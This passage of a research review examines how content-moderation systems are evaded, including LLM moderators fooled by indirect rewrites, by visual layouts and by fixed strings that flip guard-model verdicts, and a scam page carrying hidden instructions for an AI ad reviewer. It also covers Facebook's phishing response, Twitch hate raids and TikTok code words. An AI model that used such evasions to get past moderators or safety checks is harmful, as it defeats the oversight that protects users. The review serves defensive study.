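| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, and almost all of its improvement came from pornography, where the attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. In most other categories, the attack worked slightly better than before. The extra examples were existing platform posts rather than rewrites that had beaten the model, so this wasn't adversarial training. The result suggests that a platform can't expect its everyday moderation records to prepare a small model for an attacker who adapts.

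*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing adversarial training. The researchers trained a model to write toxic Chinese replies that sound less openly hostile, then disguised the wording further. The replies were newly written, with no fixed string added. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, provided feedback during training, and the researchers then tried the replies on seven other detectors. They counted a miss only if a separate check had confirmed that the reply was toxic.

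| Detector | Toxic texts missed in five public datasets | Generated replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's moderation service | 64–89% | 91.8% |
| Baidu's moderation service | 75–90% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44–68% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47–62% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40–55% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24–43% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20–32% | 41.6% |

On average the detectors missed 69.5% of the generated replies, but they also missed 52% to 60% of the toxic texts in each public dataset. Some of those misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic. Tencent and Baidu built their services to enforce particular rules, which may not match the labels researchers gave to sexist or stereotyping remarks. The comparison also omits false positives, so Qwen3-8B may have missed fewer toxic texts than Claude because it flagged more texts overall.

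Making the replies more indirect raised the average miss rate from 59.5% to 68.4%, while disguising the characters added only about one more percentage point. The language models therefore seem to handle altered text better than implied hostility.

Kang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the generated replies together with harmless public posts. Its accuracy averaged 92.0% across the five public datasets, compared with 90.8% for the same model trained on a mixture of those datasets, but it did worse on two of the five. The tests used ordinary posts rather than new attacks, so they don't show whether the retrained model is harder to fool.

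### Text that people can read and moderators miss

People see a post as it appears on the screen, but most text moderators receive only a sequence of tokens. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether a message's visual layout, another reusable evasion pattern, could exploit that difference.

The researchers tried 249 short harmful English texts on thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and open-weight guard models. They first surveyed 370 people to find layouts in which readers could still recognise the harmful message. The attacker could see only the moderator's verdict.

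With a single attempt, the ten systems reported in detail caught between 0% and 17% of the altered texts, depending on the system and the type of harm. The same systems caught 45% to 100% of the original texts. About 92% of participants recognised the harmful message in the layout used for this test.

With up to three attempts, detection fell below 1%, and at least 86% of people could still recognise the message. Extra attempts help because a system with a 17% chance of catching each one would catch all three only 0.5% of the time, if the attempts are independent. On a platform, though, the failed attempts might attract attention.

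Four older classifiers related to BERT did better than this, but still missed most of the texts when the attacker had three attempts. They caught 12% to 16%, compared with 60% to 69% of the original texts. Newer and larger systems are therefore not always harder to fool.

The human figures probably overstate how often readers would notice harmful language in a comment section, because participants knew they were looking for it and someone scrolling quickly would miss more. Participants weren't just guessing, since other groups given the same warning but shown only harmless texts wrongly reported harmful content about 3% of the time. Many of the moderator models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, so the study provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

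*Making MLLMs Blind* suggests that giving the moderator a picture of the post as readers will see it would not be a sufficient defence. Attacks on models that read images, including GPT-5, succeeded more than 90% of the time on 1,700 examples of visually disguised harmful content. Yang and colleagues think developers need to build resistance to layout changes into the model, because instructions in a prompt don't generalise well. They report that developers can adapt BERT-type classifiers by training them on altered examples, but this requires access to the model, which customers of commercial moderation services usually lack.

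The study also does not indicate how quickly companies can repair such a weakness. Yang and colleagues had not warned the six companies behind the systems before submitting the paper, but promised to do so after it was accepted. They argued that the problem was common to the whole approach and that no company could solve it alone.

### Fixed strings and guard models

In *EchoGram*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Schulz and Yeung (2025) found that fixed strings can reverse the verdicts of models that guard chatbots. Such strings are the closest modern equivalent of the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found.

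How often an added passage changes a moderator's verdict varies widely by model. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of eight automated judges on 600 chatbot replies before and after adding fixed, human-written passages. Most verdicts stayed the same. The largest effect was on GPT-4o mini, where one passage turned 19.9% of correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. The same passage changed at most 3.5% of such verdicts for three other chat models. A different passage reversed 12.3% for Llama Guard 4. No passage changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is within that model's normal variation.

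The judges assessed chatbot replies, so the rates could differ for social media posts. The researchers also wrote the passages by hand, and *FlipJev* suggests that a string found by an optimised search might be more effective.

Some of these weaknesses may also be quick to fix. When Zhou and colleagues used a different grading prompt to tell GPT-4o mini to ignore tone and judge only the harmful content, the most effective passage reversed 1.7% of verdicts instead of 19.9%. A platform that moderates with a written policy could make a similar change.

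Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a real scam page from December 2025 with hidden instructions meant to influence an AI advertisement reviewer. The group knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

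## A phishing attack on Facebook, hour by hour

Laboratory tests measure how often an evasion works, but not how long a platform takes to notice it. Platforms rarely publish that information, but *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook employees Stein, Chen and Mangla, includes an hourly chart of a real phishing attack. The attackers sent messages from hijacked accounts that lured people to a fake page, where their passwords were collected. The attack did not use triggers, so the chart is evidence about timing, not about how well triggers work.

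The Immune System was the software that checked every action on Facebook, such as sending a message or opening a page. In March 2011 it made 25 billion checks a day, using trained classifiers, hand-written rules and records of past behaviour.

### The four phases of an attack

Stein and colleagues describe the contest between attackers and the platform as a repeating cycle.

| Phase | What happens | What ends it | Who is in control |
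|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs unnoticed | The platform detects it | Attacker |
| Detect | The platform prepares a response | The response takes effect | Attacker |
| Defense | The response makes the attack ineffective | The attacker notices | Platform |
| Mutate | The attacker prepares a new version | The new version goes into use | Platform |

The Detect phase has a confusing name, because it starts after the platform has detected the attack. The length of the Attack phase is the detection time, and the length of the Detect phase is the repair time. The platform counts as being in control during the Mutate phase because the old attack has stopped working and the attacker is still preparing a new one.

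Attackers profit during the first two phases and mostly just bear costs during the last two, so the platform tries to shorten the first two and lengthen the others until the attack is unprofitable. This reasoning applies better to phishing and spam than to harassment, because people who post insults usually aren't doing it for money.

Facebook could lengthen the Defense phase by hiding its response, for example by letting a suspected phisher keep seeing their own messages while nobody else receives them. But a wrongly suspected user wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

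In an earlier phishing campaign, attackers sent messages with predictable subject lines, which Facebook easily filtered. They then disguised the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and tried other ways of sending the messages. Facebook responded by using spam reports, unusual attempts at disguise and the senders' IP addresses, which identify computers on a network. To get around the IP checks, attackers needed networks of infected computers and proxies in many countries. Facebook stopped that campaign, but similar ones kept coming.

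### From the first message to hour 8

The chart shows phishing messages sent per hour over a little more than 20 hours. Its scale goes up to 25,000 messages an hour, which gives only a rough idea of the attack's size.

The attackers began with a small set of accounts. Some of the people they messaged entered their passwords on the fake page, and the attackers used the stolen accounts to message more people. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook's system detected it in hour 8 and immediately applied a first response. It then improved the response and returned the accounts to their owners, and the number of messages fell as the attackers ran out of accounts.

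An attack that grows exponentially does the most harm in the last hours before it is detected. Suppose an attack sends 100 messages in its first hour and doubles that rate every hour. It sends 6,300 messages in the first six hours and 25,500 in the first eight, so detecting it at six hours instead of eight would prevent three quarters of the messages.

A trigger might spread differently, because phishing gives the attackers new accounts to send from, whereas a trigger spreads only if people choose to copy it. Chain letters, which Stein and colleagues also describe, may be a closer comparison because users repost them themselves. Facebook had seen these grow to between 1% and 5% of all user communication within minutes. But chain letters contain a request to pass them on, and triggers don't.

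The chart covers a single attack that Facebook chose as an illustration, so hour 8 may not be typical. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide some independent evidence in *Sunrise to Sunset*. They worked with a large financial company to track visits to phishing websites for a year. On average, security services detected an attack nearly nine hours after the first victim's visit, by which time 63% of the victims had visited. Browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect, although they more than halved the attacks' effectiveness within two hours of detection. The similarity to Facebook's hour 8 may be a coincidence, because most of these attacks probably arrived by email and different organisations detected them.

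Facebook was sometimes much faster. In *Facebook releases cyber-security system details*, Giles describes an April 2011 attack that tricked users into pasting code into their browsers. The code then sent their friends chat messages about a free iPad. Stein told Giles that such attacks could produce millions of messages a minute. Facebook's system began building a signature for the spam within seconds, using links, IP addresses and keywords. Because spammers can quickly change links and IP addresses, the system also checked which messages users reported and blocked others with similar words.

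Volume probably explains much of the difference between seconds and eight hours. A sudden flood of near-identical messages is easy to notice, while a phishing campaign that begins with a few accounts can look like ordinary activity. A trigger that only a few people use might also go unnoticed for a long time.

An engineer on Facebook's response team wrote that attacks usually began on Friday night and were well under way by the time staff looked at their computers on Saturday.

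### How Facebook tried to respond faster

At first, engineers had to write each new signal, or feature, into the Immune System's code, test it and install it on thousands of machines before a classifier could use it. Facebook then created a small programming language for features and rules, which let engineers combine existing signals in new ways. The software checked the result for errors before loading it, and neither new rules nor new models required a restart. Engineers could first try a change on separate machines that received a copy of some live traffic, to see whether it would fail or slow the site down.

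The later system described in Facebook's *Fighting spam with Haskell* kept this approach. It sent new requests to the updated rules while older requests finished on the previous ones. Facebook designed it to get changes onto the live site within minutes. Those minutes are only the last part of the repair time, because someone first has to work out what to block.

Stein and colleagues relied heavily on users to shorten the detection time. The system learned from spam reports and from less direct signs, such as deleted posts and rejected friend requests. Attackers sometimes filed false reports, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and considered the reporter's record.

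User reports would be particularly useful against triggers, because triggers don't fool the people who receive the abuse. But somebody has to see the abuse and object to it, so a trigger could circulate for much longer in a group whose members welcome abusive posts.

The system also counted repeated events, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour. It could update a simple count like this within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complicated calculations took 5 to 10 seconds, and some that covered a whole day's posts took up to a day. A similar count of unusual phrases could reveal a trigger that many people are pasting.

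Facebook had another defence against links it identified too late. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a set of conference slides, describes sending clicks through an intermediate page, where Facebook could check the link again and warn the user. Abusive comments have no equivalent second step, because the harm comes from reading them.

### What costs an attacker most to change

Text and links are poor long-term signals because attackers can easily change them. Stein's slides read, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Stein and colleagues advised choosing features based on both how hard they were for an attacker to change and how much they improved a classifier's accuracy. An IP address was harder to replace than a sentence, but attackers with enough infected computers could do it.

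Blocking a known trigger may stop most of its users for a while without doing much to stop its maker. Someone who can run a trigger search can find another with little effort, but people who only copied the string have to wait for a new one.

Language models have made it easier to reword text. *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025) reports that detector results varied significantly with the method used to rewrite the same phishing messages, even though the messages kept their purpose.

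*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared a text classifier with one that used account details, such as account age and follower counts, on 2,432 Twitter accounts. Each was scored on how well it separated bots from people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Simulated rewriting of the bots' tweets lowered the text classifier's score from 0.842 to 0.785. A harsher test, which replaced its text measurements with typical human values, lowered it to 0.466. The account-details classifier necessarily stayed at 0.981, because none of those details depended on the text. Its high score is more informative than its stability, though the accounts were collected in 2017 and 2018.

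Account age would have been less useful in the 2011 attack, because hijacked accounts have real histories and real friends. Katyal acknowledges that the study doesn't cover hijacked accounts, and suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour instead.

Facebook later tried signals that are even harder to manipulate. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that examines the accounts and groups connected to a user. An attacker can decide how many friend requests to send, but can't easily control how many their friends send. Attackers had adapted to earlier detection systems within hours, but Facebook had no reports of them adapting to this one. Over a month, the system reduced the estimated share of abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8%. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) also notes that sophisticated attackers tend to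 respond visibly when a detector starts using a feature that users can manipulate.

A developer can also train a classifier to account for these costs. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) rated how difficult each feature was to increase or decrease. During training, they assumed that attackers would change the easy features a lot and the difficult ones only a little. In a test on spam links from Twitter, the estimated cost of evading their best model was 10.6 times that of evading a model trained the ordinary way. Assuming that attackers could make larger changes generally lowered accuracy and caused more false alarms.

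Features that are hard to change are more useful against spammers than against ordinary users who post abuse. A spammer needs many accounts, and a platform can compare the traces they leave. Someone who insults a colleague may have used the same account, phone and home internet connection for ten years. The text may be the only evidence of a violation, so a moderation classifier has to keep relying on it even though it is the easiest thing to change.

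### A rough fix today or a better one tomorrow

Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. They would rather deploy a filter with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Their reasons are that attacks grow, training data goes out of date as attackers change their methods, and engineers who spend longer on one attack have less time for others.

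The example leaves out how many harmless messages the filter would check. Suppose Facebook uses the rough filter for one day and then replaces it with the better one. Compared with waiting, this spares 99,000 users from the attack but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages checked that day. If a wrongful block is as bad as being attacked, the rough filter is better only if it checks fewer than 4.95 million harmless messages (99,000 / 0.02). Facebook handled about 5 billion posts, messages and other user contributions a day, so a 2% error rate on all of them would mean roughly 100 million mistakes.

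The result also depends on how fast the attack grows. If it would reach only 2,000 users by tomorrow, acting today spares 1,000 of them, and the limit drops to 50,000 harmless messages.

A rough filter is easiest to justify if it applies to few messages and its mistakes are easy to reverse. The sample rule in the 2011 paper meets both conditions. It checks only private messages that contain a link, requires high scores from two classifiers, and moves suspicious messages to a spam folder instead of deleting them. A phishing victim might lose their account and unknowingly expose their friends, so misplacing a few messages may be acceptable.

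Wrongful blocking can do more damage when a filter covers public posts. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, a Facebook system for removing links to abusive websites also removed many legitimate posts. South China Morning Post's *Facebook says bug in anti-spam system mistook legitimate news stories* (2020) quotes the company saying it had restored them all. According to NDTV's *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam*, the affected links included articles from Axios and The Atlantic. Facebook blamed a bug, but a rule rushed out during an attack could fail in the same way, and restoring a news story later doesn't fully undo the harm if people needed it that day.

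It is hard to tell how well Facebook's own trade-off worked. The Immune System could exempt a small group of users from a new rule and compare them with everyone else, which would have helped measure its mistakes. But *Detecting Malicious Content on Facebook* (2015) points out that Stein and colleagues published no evaluation of how accurately the system caught malicious content. Their case for speed rests on reasoning and experience.

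Later work at Facebook by Xu and colleagues gave more weight to mistakes, prioritising precision because abusive accounts are rare. This is compatible with the earlier approach because their system looked for accounts that other checks had missed and wasn't meant to stop an outbreak within hours.

A platform can also reduce the harm of a mistake by choosing a milder response. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that chooses between responses such as blocking a request and asking the user to solve a puzzle. The system predicts how much abuse would follow each response and how much the response would inconvenience ordinary users. In tests against automated data collection, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with hand-written rules, with no measured harm to ordinary use.

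Within minutes, a platform could start blocking every post that contains a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes", and it would catch almost no innocent posts except those warning other users about the string. Blocking a common friendly word would catch far more innocent posts, so the platform would need a more careful fix, and the evasion would keep working until that fix was ready.

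## Hate raids on Twitch and code words on TikTok

The 2011 phishing attack grew because each stolen account gave the attackers new people to write to. Evasive text can also spread when someone programs many accounts to repeat it, or when users copy it from one another. The 2021 "hate raids" on Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, are a well-documented example of automated repetition. The code words people use on TikTok spread by copying. Neither case involved a universal trigger, but a trigger could spread in either way.

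### What a hate raid looked like

Twitch viewers type messages into a chat panel beside the live video. In a hate raid, a crowd of accounts, usually automated, fills the panel with abuse. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) explains that the name comes from Twitch's "raids" feature, which lets streamers send their viewers to another channel when they finish. In a different paper with the same main title, Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) measured how the attacks worked.

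The researchers collected 244.7 million chat messages from 9,664 Twitch channels between September 2 and 16, 2021. To find the raids, they started with a list of 1.3 million suspected bot accounts compiled by Twitch users. Of these accounts, 516 had posted in the collected chats. The researchers then looked for other messages that were at least 95% identical to the ones those accounts had sent, and repeated the search until it found nothing new. They measured similarity by how many single-character changes it takes to turn one message into another, so two 200-character messages could differ by about ten characters and still match. The search added 1,067 accounts.

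The search found 60 raids on 57 channels, with 2,947 messages, or about 12 of every million messages. The median raid involved 32 accounts and 36 messages, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds, which is too short for a human moderator to do much.

Accounts in the same raid posted nearly the same message with small random differences, and much of the wording reappeared in other channels. Such differences can get past a filter that looks for exact copies, but the approximate matching that Han and colleagues used still caught the messages. In two channels, a second raid followed within half an hour of the first, with a new shared message. The raiders may have written it beforehand. Either way, a platform that blocked only the first message would have missed the second.

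The similarity is partly a product of the method, which finds near-copies and would have missed a raid in which unlisted accounts each worded the abuse differently. Such a raid might still leave other signs. Nearly all the bots had usernames that looked like random letters and numbers, and a quarter of the accounts were less than about two days old when they first posted.

### Whom the raiders targeted

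Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, but only about one in ten of the targeted streamers appeared to be Black. Han and colleagues call this material "canned hate" because the raiders reused it regardless of who the streamer was.

Raiders didn't choose channels entirely at random, though. Twitch lets streamers add tags that help viewers find them. Tags for Black or African American streamers appeared on 9.6% of the raided channels and 0.2% of the others, while LGBTQIA+ tags appeared on 13.5% of the raided channels and 2.4% of the others. Raiders may have used the tags to find targets, but the percentages for raided channels represent only about five and eight channels.

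The seven streamers whom Han and colleagues interviewed, all Black, LGBTQ+ or both, described much worse attacks. One said raiders disrupted about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour broadcast, and another had blocked 300,000 to 400,000 suspected bots at a time. Some attackers also published home addresses. Eric Vice, another streamer, estimated that raiders hit his channel 12 times, according to WNYC's *Twitch Users Are Boycotting Over Attacks Targeting Black, Queer And Disabled People*.

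The chat data probably missed many attacks of this kind. To protect the privacy of small communities, Han and colleagues included only channels that averaged at least 100 viewers, but nearly 99% of Twitch streams had fewer than 50. The 16-second raid is therefore typical of larger channels in those two weeks, but perhaps not of the most harmful attacks.

### From the first complaints to the lawsuit

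Public statements, news reports and Twitch's own lawsuit give the following sequence.

- May 22, 2021: A Black streamer complains publicly about bots and harassment, in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *When action leads to inaction*. TechRadar adds that streamers had asked Twitch for help with such attacks for years.
- August 6: Attackers flood the chat of RekItRaven, a Black streamer, who responds by starting the hashtag #TwitchDoBetter, according to Gizmodo Australia.
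- August 8–10: Someone using the name CruzzControl spams a channel with slurs and descriptions of violence, according to the complaint that Twitch (2021) later filed in court.
- August 11: Twitch announces that it has found "a vulnerability in our proactive filters" and released an update to close the gap. Video Games Chronicle's *Twitch admits it ‘needs to do more’ to address streamer harassment* carries the statement.
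- August 20: Twitch says it is continually updating its banned-word filters to catch variations on slurs. Tubefilter (2021) also quotes its explanation for sharing few details, which is that attackers look for ways around each fix.
- September 1: Streamers and viewers boycott the site for a day.
- September 9: Twitch sues CruzzControl and a second person, known as CreatineOverdose. It doesn't know their legal names but believes that they live in the Netherlands and Austria.
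- September 29: Streamers can now require people to verify a phone number before chatting, as Twitch's *Securing your Chat with Phone and Email Verification* (2021) announces.
- Late 2021: Twitch adds a machine-learning tool that looks for banned users who have returned under new names. It is on by default, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch's new 'machine learning' ban evasion detector will be switched on*.
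- March 2022: A new wave of abuse targets women and LGBTQ+ streamers. Gfinity Esports reports that people had organised it through an outside site.
- November 30, 2022: Twitch releases Shield Mode, which applies a streamer's chosen safety settings with one click, as described in Engadget's *Twitch's new 'Shield Mode' is a one-button anti-harassment tool for streamers*.

These dates don't show how long the gap in the filters went undetected. Twitch announced the update five days after the attack on RekItRaven but didn't say what the gap was or when anyone first exploited it. Raids had been a problem for months before they drew wide attention in August, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch sues hate raiders*, so earlier raiders may have used the same gap. In its statement, Twitch thanked users for sharing their experiences just before mentioning the gap, which suggests that their complaints helped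 the company find it.

### Did the raids fall after the fixes?

The raids continued after the August update. Every raid in the chat data took place at least three weeks later, and Twitch told the court on September 9 that the defendants were still attacking. Han and colleagues also describe a major spike in late September. The update may still have stopped some attacks, but nobody has published a count of raids before and after it.

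Twitch accused the defendants of continually changing their code to avoid detection, much as attackers do in the "Mutate" phase of Facebook's cycle. It linked nearly 3,000 bot accounts to CruzzControl alone. According to the complaint, CruzzControl had also shown other people how the bots worked, so the method spread by imitation. The complaint is one side's account, but Twitch did admit that its countermeasures hadn't been enough.

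Phone verification made new accounts harder to set up, regardless of what they posted. One number could verify up to five accounts, and if Twitch suspended one of them across the site, it suspended them all. But the requirement was off until a streamer turned it on.

The best public evidence of a later decline comes from user reports. Reports in the category that includes hateful conduct rose 27% over the year but declined towards the end, after Twitch had introduced phone verification and other measures, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch enforcement rate on reports of violations dropped to 11% in 2021*. The decline is consistent with fewer raids, but the category also covers sexual harassment and other abuse, and people may have tired of reporting. One streamer told Han and colleagues that raids might be rarer, or that people might have stopped posting about them. Even if raids fell,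 Twitch had made several changes and sued two alleged raiders within a few months, so it's impossible to tell from the decline which measure worked.

Enforcement counts are even less informative. Kotaku reports that Twitch removed more than 15 million bots, and ESN that it blocked over 75 million potentially harmful messages in 2022. Either number could rise because Twitch's detection improved or because attacks increased. ESN also notes that it is unclear how many of the blocked messages were related to raids.

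Han and colleagues report that people carried out the March 2022 wave of attacks by hand, so bot-detection tools would probably not have stopped them. In Engadget's *Twitch will launch an improved reporting and appeals process in 2022*, Twitch executive Hession concedes that the company will probably never eliminate raids entirely.

### Volunteers moved faster than Twitch

Twitch users built their first defences within days of the raids gaining public attention. On August 14, 2021, a developer called Sery asked other users for examples of raid messages. Within a couple of weeks, Sery's bot could lock down a chat and check new arrivals against shared lists of suspicious accounts. Two months after the bot appeared, more than 55,000 channels had installed it. Another streamer made a "panic button" that restricted the chat to subscribers and cleared existing messages. Twitch released its official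 equivalent, Shield Mode, about 15 months after Sery's appeal.

A Twitch executive told Digiday that tools take months because the company builds them for worldwide use. Volunteers had an easier job because each streamer could decide whether to install a bot, and a viewer blocked by mistake lost access to one chat instead of the whole site. Thousands of people chose to use these bots, which were the kind of quick, rough filter that Facebook's engineers had argued for using during an attack.

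Most of these defences didn't depend on the wording of the abuse. Locking the chat stops new slurs and universal triggers as well as known slurs, but it also shuts out newcomers, and one streamer worried that this would hurt their channel's growth. Some volunteers joined the Discord chat groups where raiders organised, and reported them, until the raiders responded with security measures of their own.

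### When a filter looks for words

Twitch also lets streamers use AutoMod, a tool that holds suspicious messages for review. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested it by sending more than 107,000 comments from four datasets to channels the researchers had set up. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to such messages, AutoMod caught every message. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or support people.

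These are the worst results, not averages, but they suggest that AutoMod relied heavily on particular words. Like a keyword list, such a filter forces people who use sensitive words for good reasons to find substitutes, as many did on TikTok.

### Why TikTok users adopt code words

"Algospeak" means replacing or altering words to avoid automated moderation. A user might respell a word, replace it with one that sounds similar, or use an unrelated emoji. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko use interviews about harmless subjects that seem unwelcome on the platform to examine why creators do this.

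The researchers spoke to 19 creators in June and July 2022. The creators had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, sexual assault, race, LGBTQ+ life, comedy and books. Most said they used code words to keep legitimate videos from disappearing. A creator who taught people about sexual assault reported that TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". The same creator lost another video after mentioning Nazis. A sex educator complained that TikTok took down an anatomical diagram while leaving up explicit material and hate speech.

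Nine of the 19 thought moderation was biased against groups they belonged to or supported. They couldn't see why TikTok had acted, so their accounts don't prove bias in any particular decision. But their suspicion had some basis, because TikTok had previously restricted the visibility of LGBTQ+, disabled and obese users who had broken no rule. A health educator in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* similarly describes platforms flagging posts about "completely innocent topics".

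The interviews can't show what share of algospeak serves a legitimate purpose. The researchers found the creators by searching TikTok for 70 known code words, and skipped videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. They contacted 198 people, and about one in ten took part. Selecting creators this way was sensible for studying harmless uses, but it left out many people who might use the same methods to sell drugs or spread hatred.

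If a classifier treats a code word as proof of bad intent, it will penalise people who adopted the word because of an earlier moderation mistake. Adversarial training could have the same effect if the defender collects disguised texts only from posts that broke the rules.

### How creators work out what TikTok filters

TikTok doesn't publish a list of filtered words, so creators guess which words to avoid. Nine of the 19 described trial and error, such as changing a word after TikTok removed a video and posting again. Others read the platform's rules or watched what fellow creators avoided. Sixteen believed that TikTok searched on-screen text, captions or hashtags for keywords. Several thought it also checked speech, so some of them whispered sensitive words or said code words instead.

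This resembles a black-box attack, but creators have much poorer information than a researcher would. A video can do badly because of its wording, its images, a user report or chance. Suppose TikTok wrongly restricts 10% of a creator's videos at random. If the creator switches to a code word after a restriction, the next video has a 90% chance of avoiding one even if the code word has no effect, and the code word will seem to have worked. One creator estimated that code words were about 90% effective. Without comparing similar videos that used the ordinary word, nobody can tell how much of that success came from the code word.

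The creators disagreed about which topics needed code words. One who talked openly about abortion was surprised that others used code for it. Unnecessary code words can survive for a long time because they take little effort to use, and a person who always uses one never finds out whether the ordinary word would have been fine.

### How code words spread and wear out

People learn code words by seeing them in use, and some then adopt them for reasons unrelated to moderation. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023) attributes this to TikTok users' habit of imitating and remixing jokes. Users also put code words in posts that TikTok was unlikely to remove, as a joke, a comment on society or a sign of political sympathy. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak’s grocery store* describes how some code words have spread to journalism, and a student columnist in The DePaulia admits to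 using them out of habit. The columnist's impression, which is not based on measurement, is that many users censored themselves more carefully after US investors took control of TikTok in January 2026.

Viewers can't understand a new code word until enough people use it, and by then TikTok can work out what it means too. Fourteen of the 19 creators considered code words effective, but twelve had noticed TikTok detecting them. They found that altered spellings stopped working sooner than entirely new words. Software can often undo an altered spelling, but it has to learn a new word's meaning from how people use it.

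The researchers got somewhat firmer evidence when they typed the 70 code words into TikTok's search box to find creators. Three of the words produced a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline instead of videos, so TikTok evidently recognised those three by June 2022. The other 67 still returned results, although TikTok's search may use different lists from the systems that check videos.

Creators responded with emojis, gestures and new words. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) treats algospeak as something people now build by combining different forms of communication, not just by changing text, which makes a list of banned spellings even less adequate. The study concerns how the manipulation works, and neither it nor the 2022 interviews measured how long a typical code word lasts.

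TikTok can also make its original mistake worse when it learns a code word. If it wrongly removes a health lesson for using a sexual term and then bans the substitute, the lesson is still blocked and the educator will look for a third word. A moderator that understood the code word and recognised the video as a health lesson could leave it up.

### How close each case comes to a universal trigger

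| | Raid message on Twitch | Code word on TikTok | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays nearly the same | Most of the message | A word or symbol | The added string |
| What it can disguise | The message it belongs to | One subject | Almost any violating text |
| What a person needs to spread it | Accounts and software | Knowledge of its meaning | The string |
| What readers need to know | Nothing | Its meaning | Nothing, if they ignore the string |
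| What a platform could notice | Near-copies from new accounts | Growing use of a new word | The same string in unrelated posts |

Hate raids resemble universal triggers in that one person can prepare a text and automated accounts can repeat it in any channel. But the repeated text is the abuse itself, so it doesn't help anyone get a different insult past the filter. If raiders added a universal trigger to their messages, it might get them past the text classifier, but the burst of posts from new accounts would still reveal the raid.

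A code word spreads more like a trigger does, since anyone can copy it into their own post. It can also work on several platforms without anyone testing it on each, much as a trigger can transfer between models. But its effect is much narrower, because a substitute for a sexual term doesn't hide a threat. It also replaces the word the filter is looking for, whereas a trigger outweighs that word.

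TikTok's experience also suggests how a trigger could become harder to block. Creators who feared wrongful removal might paste a rumoured "safe" string into harmless posts, just as they adopted code words they may not have needed. The string would then appear in thousands of lawful videos as well as abusive ones. A platform could still find it easily, but removing every post containing it might mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. The platform would do better to ignore the string and judge the rest of the post.

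## How long Meta and other platforms take to update a classifier

A platform that decides to ignore a known string and judge the rest of the post still has to write, test and deploy that change. Retraining a classifier is much more work and can take months. Companies have published times for parts of this process but rarely all of it, so one company's "hours" and another's "weeks" may refer to different tasks.

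### The steps of a repair

A repair can have up to seven steps:

1. Confirming the pattern: staff gather examples and check that the evasion, rather than chance or an unclear policy, explains why the posts got through.
2. Writing or changing a rule: this may mean a blocklist entry, a few lines of code or a new sentence in the policy.
3. Collecting labels: people mark example posts as violating or harmless.
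4. Retraining: engineers train the classifier on the new labels.
5. Testing for false positives: they run the new version on ordinary posts and count the mistakes.
6. Release: the new version goes into service.
7. Rechecking: the platform looks again at posts it has already published, because those that got through stay up otherwise.

The table shows which steps each of four common fixes requires. Text normalisation converts disguised text back into ordinary text before the classifier scores it, for example by replacing lookalike letters.

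| Step | Blocked string | Text normalisation | Revised policy prompt | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write or change a rule | Add the string | Write the conversion code | Edit the policy | Only if the policy was unclear |
| Collect labels | No | A few, for testing | A few, for testing | Many |
| Retrain | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Test for false positives | Brief if the string is rare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
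| Release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recheck old posts | Text search | Score them again | Score them again | Score them again |

A platform can release an updated classifier in minutes, as Facebook could with its older anti-spam system, but testing is harder to rush. If a new version wrongly flags none of 200 harmless posts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless posts with none wrongly flagged.

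### Few-Shot Learner and the wait for labels

Labelling was the main bottleneck at Meta, according to its *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021). Meta typically took several months to collect and label the thousands or even millions of examples a system needed to recognise a new type of content. It built Few-Shot Learner to work with far fewer examples.

Engineers trained the system on billions of general language examples, then on violating and borderline posts that Meta had labelled over the years, and finally on short explanations of a new policy. Staff could then give it a policy description alone, a description with fewer than 50 examples, or a small set of examples for further training. The first two options skip retraining, and all three shorten labelling.

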